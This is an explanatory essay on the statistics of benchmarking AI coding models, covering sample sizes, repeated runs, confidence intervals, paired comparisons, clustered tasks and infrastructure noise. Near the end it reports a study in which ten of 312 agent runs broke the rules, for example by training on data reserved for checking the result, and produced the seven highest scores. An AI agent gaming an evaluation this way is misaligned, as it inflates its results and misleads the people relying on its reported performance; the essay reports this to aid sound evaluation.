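Tasks that involve outside services are the hardest to find. Badertdinov and colleagues include only projects that run in a single container (an isolated environment with everything the software needs), which they acknowledge limits coverage of systems with several services, external databases or message queues. PolyCodeEval leaves out projects that depend on unavailable private services. A benchmark can therefore cover many languages and still have hardly any tasks in which an application takes a payment and records it in a separate database.

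### Choosing which combinations to test

A coverage grid is a table that shows how many tasks a benchmark has for each combination of features, such as language, runtime version and complexity. PolyCodeEval includes one for language and size. All 29 of its Java file tasks require fewer than 500 lines, so the 82.8% result for Java files applies only to short ones. Only two of the 150 file tasks, one in C++ and one in JavaScript, require more than 6,000 lines.

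Three languages, two runtime versions of each and three levels of complexity make 18 cells. If a benchmark's 100 tasks are spread evenly, each cell has five or six. One more success then changes a cell's score by 17 or 20 percentage points, so comparing two cells is almost meaningless. Adding a choice between two frameworks would double the number of cells to 36 and leave two or three tasks in each. ExpertCrowd-SWE has 100 tasks in 11 languages, an average of only about nine per language before any further division.

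Broader comparisons are still possible, because each language and each level of complexity has about 33 tasks, and the older and newer runtimes have 50 each. But the benchmark's makers must spread the tasks evenly across the combinations of language, complexity and runtime to separate the effect of the language from that of the runtime.

Most people who test a model for a particular purpose need only some combinations of language, runtime and version. Suppose a company wants to move 200 applications to newer runtimes: 120 run on Java 11, 60 on Java 17 and 20 on an old version of Node.js. It has no reason to include Python. If it divides 100 test tasks in proportion, the three groups get 60, 30 and 10, which is sensible if the company wants to know what share of all its upgrades will succeed.

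Ten tasks are too few, however, if the company also has to decide whether to use the model for the Node.js applications. It could use 40, 30 and 30 tasks and weight the three scores by each group's share of the applications, as with levels of complexity. Without the weights, Node.js would count for 30% of the overall score, although it makes up only 10% of the work.

The company can record which frameworks, libraries and databases each task uses, rather than create a separate cell for each one. It can then check that the mix resembles its own applications. If most of its applications use a database, most of the test tasks should too.

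## What a small set of tasks can and cannot show

A company that tests a model on ten Node.js applications may want to know how reliably the model upgrades those ten, or how often it would succeed on other applications like them. The same results have a different margin of error for each question.

### Why repeated runs cannot replace tasks

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, split the uncertainty in a score into a part that comes from the choice of tasks and a part that comes from luck in individual runs. If a benchmark is a random sample of some larger body of tasks, the variance of its score is

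variance = (between-task variance + within-task variance / runs) / tasks,

where "runs" is the number of runs per task. Let p be the model's chance of solving a given task. The between-task variance measures how much p differs from one task to another. The within-task variance is the average of p(1 − p), which is zero for a task the model always or never solves and largest for one it solves half the time. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, and a score usually lies within about two standard errors of the true value.

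Running each task more times reduces only the within-task part of the variance in the estimated success rate, while adding tasks reduces the between-task part as well. Suppose a model always solves 50% of tasks, never solves 30%, and solves the other 20% half the time. Its true success rate is 60%, the between-task variance is 0.19 and the within-task variance is 0.05.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error for tasks like these | Standard error for these tasks only |
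|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4.9 points | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 5 | 4.5 points | 1.0 point |
| 100 | unlimited | 4.4 points | 0 |
| 200 | 1 | 3.5 points | 1.6 points |

Running 200 tasks once each predicts the model's success on new tasks better than running 100 tasks any number of times. The last column leaves out between-task variance because the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty for someone who cares only about the tasks tested.

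Zhou and colleagues measured both parts for 16 models. They took the 100 newest free problems on LeetCode in March 2026, dropped one because some requests went unanswered, and ran each model five times per problem with each of two sets of instructions. When they compared each model with the next one in the ranking, they could not tell at the 95% level which was better for 12 of the 15 pairs, including those among the top three. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the top of the SWE-bench leaderboard.

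More runs would not have helped much, because on average a model solved about 80% of the problems either every time or never. Compared with a single run per problem, even unlimited runs could narrow the margin of error by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model whose results varied most. The five runs had already achieved most of that reduction. These figures apply to short contest problems run at a fairly low temperature (the setting that controls randomness). Repeated runs would help more on a benchmark with more tasks of medium difficulty.

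Repetition can still be a good use of money if tasks are expensive. Zhou and colleagues show that the best number of runs per task is

runs = √(within-task variance × cost of a task / (between-task variance × cost of a run)).

If a task costs $2,000 to write and a run costs $5, the model in the example above should run each task about ten times. A budget of $200,000 pays for 99 tasks with one run each or 97 with ten. Using ten runs reduces the standard error from 4.9 to 4.5 points, but more runs could not reduce it much further.

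### How many runs a fixed benchmark needs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) seem to give the opposite advice in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, where they recommend more runs. They tested three open models in two harnesses and at two temperatures, running each combination ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within each combination, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, although nothing had changed between runs.

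Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation between runs. On one Django task, two runs of the same model began with 93 identical tokens of reasoning and then diverged. In one run, the model searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

The number of runs needed to detect a difference between two models follows from

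runs per model = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²,

where s is the standard deviation of the score from run to run and d is the true difference. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With s at 1.5 points, the median in the study, each model needs about 9 runs to detect a difference of 2 points and 36 to detect a difference of 1 point.

This doesn't conflict with Zhou and colleagues' results, because every run used the same 500 tasks and s therefore excludes between-task variance. Nine runs are enough to show that a new harness raises the score on SWE-bench Verified by two points, which may be all its developer wants to know, but they don't show that it would do better on 500 other bugs.

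The study also suggests that repetition helps more with coding agents than with contest problems. One model, DeepSWE-Preview (which shares only its name with the DeepSWE benchmark), scored 34.4% in one harness, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. That implies a within-task variance of 500 × 0.015² ≈ 0.11, about half of the total variance of 0.344 × 0.656 ≈ 0.23. With unlimited runs, the margin for new tasks would be nearly 30% narrower than with one, though this estimate is rough because the standard deviation comes from only ten runs. The same model solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% on all five. Those two figures are much more useful than the average to someone who needs dependable results on a known set of tasks.

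### Margins of error for one score

If a model scores 80% on 500 tasks with one run each, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.5 points. If researchers drew many samples of tasks and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The table shows how the interval widens with fewer tasks. Its intervals are calculated with a method that also works for small samples.

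| Result | Score | 95% interval (Wilson method) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 of 500 | 80% | 76% to 83% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 38% to 96% |

The formula used for the 500 tasks relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show how the formula fails with few tasks. If a model solves 19 of 20, the formula gives a range from 85% to 105%. If the model solves all 20, the standard error is zero, as if the model were certain to solve every future task.

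The formula can also mislead when its results look sensible. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 small benchmarks with known true success rates. The formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 tasks, and less often with fewer. They recommend the Wilson method or a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely and updates on the results. Both are in standard statistical software. The Clopper-Pearson method is safer because its 95% intervals are guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, but they are often wider than necessary.

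Suppose a researcher uses a model to upgrade five sample applications and all five pass their tests. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the model's success rate runs from 48% to 100%. A model with a true success rate of 48% would pass all five with probability 0.48⁵ ≈ 2.5%, the cutoff at each end of a two-sided 95% interval. The Wilson method puts the lower limit at 57% and the Bayesian method at 54%. By all three methods, five successes out of five are compatible with a model that fails on four applications out of ten.

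Comparing two models on so few tasks is even less informative. Suppose one model upgrades five of five applications and another upgrades three of five different ones. If the models were equally good, both of the failures would still fall on the same model with probability 20/45 ≈ 0.44, because 20 of the 45 possible pairs of attempts belong to a single model. This is the p-value of Fisher's exact test, which works for samples of any size. Five successes against two gives p ≈ 0.17, and the gap has to widen to five against one before p falls just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

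### Comparing models on the same tasks

Comparisons become more precise when both models attempt the same tasks, because some tasks are hard for every model and affect both scores alike. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference on each task and working out the standard error from those differences. If A and B are the two models and r is the correlation between their results across tasks, the standard error of the difference is

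SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B).

Suppose model A solves 400 of 500 tasks and model B solves 385, a lead of three percentage points. From the two scores alone, the 95% margin for the difference is about 5.1 points, so model B could be better. But suppose the task-by-task results show that both models solved 370 tasks, A alone solved 30 and B alone solved 15. The correlation between the models' results is then 0.74 and the margin shrinks to 2.6 points, which puts A ahead by between 0.4 and 5.6 points. If A alone had solved 60 tasks and B alone 45, the scores would be the same but the margin would be 4.0 points, and the lead could be due to chance. Readers can do this calculation only if benchmark makers publish each model's result on every task.

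For small sets, an exact sign test avoids relying on the central limit theorem. It uses only the tasks that one model solved and the other didn't, and its p-value is the probability that fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly. Six such tasks that all favor one model give p = 2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.03, while five give 0.06. So if two models each get one run on the same five applications, even five successes against none would not reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

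Miller also gives a formula for planning the number of tasks:

tasks = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D + W_A / runs + W_B / runs) / d².

Here D is the variance across tasks of the true difference between the models' chances of success, W_A and W_B are the two models' within-task variances, and d is the difference to detect. The table uses D = 1/9 and W_A = W_B = 1/6, the values from one of Miller's examples.

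| Difference to detect | Tasks needed, one run each | Tasks needed, five runs each | Tasks needed, unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 3,880 | 1,550 | 970 |
| 5 points | 1,400 | 560 | 350 |
| 10 points | 350 | 140 | 90 |
| 20 points | 90 | 35 | 22 |

Closely related models often succeed on the same tasks, which makes D smaller and reduces these numbers. The smallest values in the table are rough because the formula relies on the bell curve.

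Repeating runs helps more here than in Zhou and colleagues' estimate for a single score. Pairing removes much of the variation caused by task difficulty, so luck in individual runs makes up more of what remains, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also points out. In this example, unlimited runs would halve the margin, but they would not let a benchmark of 100 tasks detect a three-point difference on tasks like these.

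### Leads that disappear on new tasks

A developer who tries many variants on the same small set of tasks will usually find one that seems better by luck. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, reports several examples from a contest entry built with Google's open Gemma 4 models. In one, an agent design solved 20 of 30 tasks and the baseline solved 17. A revised version of that design then solved 19 of 40 further tasks, and the baseline solved 20.

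Nguyen later picked the leading variant from each of three rounds of tests on 48 tasks. The three beat the baseline by 1.0, 5.2 and 6.2 points. Each variant then had one trial on new tasks, under a rule fixed in advance. Two did slightly worse than the baseline. The other beat it by 4.1 points but missed the required level of significance, so its trial neither confirmed nor ruled out an improvement.

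Choosing which tasks to count after seeing the results is worse. In simulations where a variant was no better than the baseline, it passed Nguyen's rule less than 2% of the time. When the simulated evaluator first dropped the tasks with the worst results, the variant passed 32% of the time on a set of 72 tasks and 41% on a set of 200. An evaluator may have good reason to drop a faulty task, but should decide without knowing which model the decision would help.

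### Tasks from the same project or author

The calculations so far treat every task as independent. Tasks from one repository share code, tests and conventions, so a model that struggles with one may struggle with the rest. The same can happen with tasks by one author, as in ExpertCrowd-SWE, where 17 people wrote all 100 tasks. Statisticians call such groups clusters. When every cluster has m tasks, the variance of the score grows by the design effect,

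design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between results on two tasks from the same cluster.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, five from each of 20 repositories, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 100 tasks give about as much information as 100/2.2 ≈ 45 independent ones. A score of 80% then has a margin of error of about 11.6 points instead of 7.8. Taking one task from each of 100 repositories would keep the margin at 7.8 points.

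One large cluster can reduce the effective sample size much more. When clusters differ in size, m is the average cluster size weighted by the number of tasks in each cluster. Django supplies 850 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks, which alone makes m at least 850²/2,294 ≈ 315. Even if ρ were only 0.05, the design effect would be at least 16.7, and the full benchmark would provide no more evidence about other projects than about 137 independent tasks. The 0.05 is an assumption, but the calculation shows why adding more Django tasks would help little.

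Standard errors in published results can be far too small if they ignore clusters of related questions. Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the usual one on DROP, which has 9,622 reading questions about 588 passages, and almost twice the usual one on MGSM, which has 250 math questions in ten languages. The same caution applies to code benchmarks that translate each task into several programming languages.

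Repeated runs of one task also form a cluster. Zhou and colleagues ran 99 problems five times each, and the median correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.74. This gives a design effect of about 4, so the interval for new problems should be about twice as wide as the one obtained by pooling all 495 results as if they were independent. For a claim about only these 99 problems, the pooled interval is about twice as wide as it should be, because pooling treats lasting differences in difficulty between problems as random variation.

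Clusters also limit how well a large gain generalizes. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) reports that changing the harness raised one model's score on SWE-bench Verified tasks by 17.2 points. The tasks came from 11 repositories; the score rose in six, stayed the same in five and fell in none. A sign test on the repositories, corrected for testing several outcomes, gives p = 0.0625. The sign test ignores the size of the gains, and an interval that accounts for size runs from 9.6 to 20.1 points. The improvement is therefore probably real, but 11 repositories are not many to generalize from.

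Even the corrected standard errors become unreliable when there are few clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on the corrected errors were too narrow in small samples, and that only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage.

### Noise from computing resources

In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (2026), Anthropic tested six levels of computing resources and found that resources alone changed scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by six points. At the strictest level, the system stopped any task that exceeded its recommended memory, even briefly. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks at that level, 2.1% when the limit was three times higher, and 0.5% with no limit.

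Tripling the memory limit made the test more stable without clearly raising scores. Removing the limit then added almost four points. With ample memory, models could use methods that would otherwise crash. On one statistical-modelling task, some AI models began by installing several large data-science packages. This worked under generous limits, but under strict ones the system ran out of memory during installation. A model that wrote the mathematics itself would have avoided this problem, so the memory limit can change which model scores highest.

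The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 tasks ten times each and found that five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. It advises readers to be skeptical of leads below three points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

Adding tasks doesn't average out this kind of error. If one model always runs with more memory, its advantage remains as tasks are added, while the calculated margin of error shrinks. Evaluators can avoid the problem by running all models on the same machines with the same limits. Terminal-Bench's developers used Anthropic's method to set the time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, and report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

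### Errors that no confidence interval covers

A confidence interval describes the body of tasks from which the sample was drawn. The five applications in the upgrade example are sample applications from GitHub, so at best the result applies to other sample applications there. Suppose the model can upgrade 95% of those but only 60% of business applications. A test on 500 of the GitHub applications would give about 95%, plus or minus 1.9 percentage points. That interval would be correct for GitHub sample applications but far too high for business applications.

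Many benchmarks are not drawn from a clear population of tasks. Their makers take whatever tasks install successfully, or choose tasks that current models fail. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their set was just the latest problems at one moment, so any claim about "problems like these" is an idealization.

A company with a list of its applications is one of the few cases in which the population is known exactly, and it can do better by drawing from the list at random. If it has 200 applications, tests 100 of them and sees 80 succeed, the usual margin of error is 7.8 points. But half of the applications have already been tested, so the margin for all 200 shrinks by a factor of √(1 − 100/200) ≈ 0.71, to about 5.5 points.

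The confidence interval doesn't account for bias from contamination. If the finished upgrades were in the model's training data, testing it on 500 more applications with published upgrades would only give a more precise estimate of an inflated success rate.

Faulty tasks have a similar effect. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points, more than the usual margin of error for 89 tasks. The ranking hardly changed, so in this case the original scores were more reliable for comparing agents than for estimating how many tasks each could do.

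### What small sets are good for

A single success can prove that something is possible. If a model correctly upgrades one application whose upgrade nobody has published, that shows the model can do such work without copying the answer. The application need not be typical, but someone should check the upgrade with more than the application's own tests. One failure is equally good evidence against a claim that a model always succeeds.

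Small sets can also reveal large differences. Suppose two models attempt the same 20 tasks. The first solves 18, and the second solves 8 of those 18 and neither of the other two. The sign test gives p ≈ 0.002, and a team choosing between the models for similar work would hardly need more tasks. If the second model had solved 14 of the 18, p would be 0.125, and the team would need more tasks or another reason to choose. This is why the 20 to 50 tasks that Anthropic suggests can be enough early in a product's development.

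Routine checks don't need precise estimates either. The small version of *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for comparing harnesses, has ten tasks in each of eight languages and costs about a quarter as much to run as the full version. It is meant for debugging, checking that an update has not broken anything, and making preliminary comparisons. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts which tasks a model will solve, so that developers can test a new model and harness on a small subset chosen during testing. Such a subset can only estimate the score on the full benchmark, and it shares any faults in the benchmark's tasks.

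Even one task can be useful to a team that wants a good result on that task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had six combinations of AI agent and model improve a program that predicts late flights, running each combination 52 times. They scored each result by AUC, here the chance that the program rates a late flight as riskier than a punctual one. For the typical combination, the standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, more than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' averages.

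Three runs were too few to rank the combinations, because comparisons based on three runs favored the weaker one 28% to 44% of the time. Keeping the best of three valid attempts still raised the median AUC by 0.0081 compared with a single attempt. A team that only wants a better program can therefore get one from a few attempts, even if it doesn't know which agent is best.

A small set also makes it practical to inspect every result closely. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used two programs to trace how data flowed through every delivered solution and then read each suspicious case. Ten of the 312 runs had broken the rules, for example by training on data meant only for checking the result. Those ten included the seven highest scores, and without them the best AUC fell from 0.8293 to 0.7695. With five upgraded applications, a developer can read every change, open the payment page that the tests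 never load and find out why an upgrade failed.
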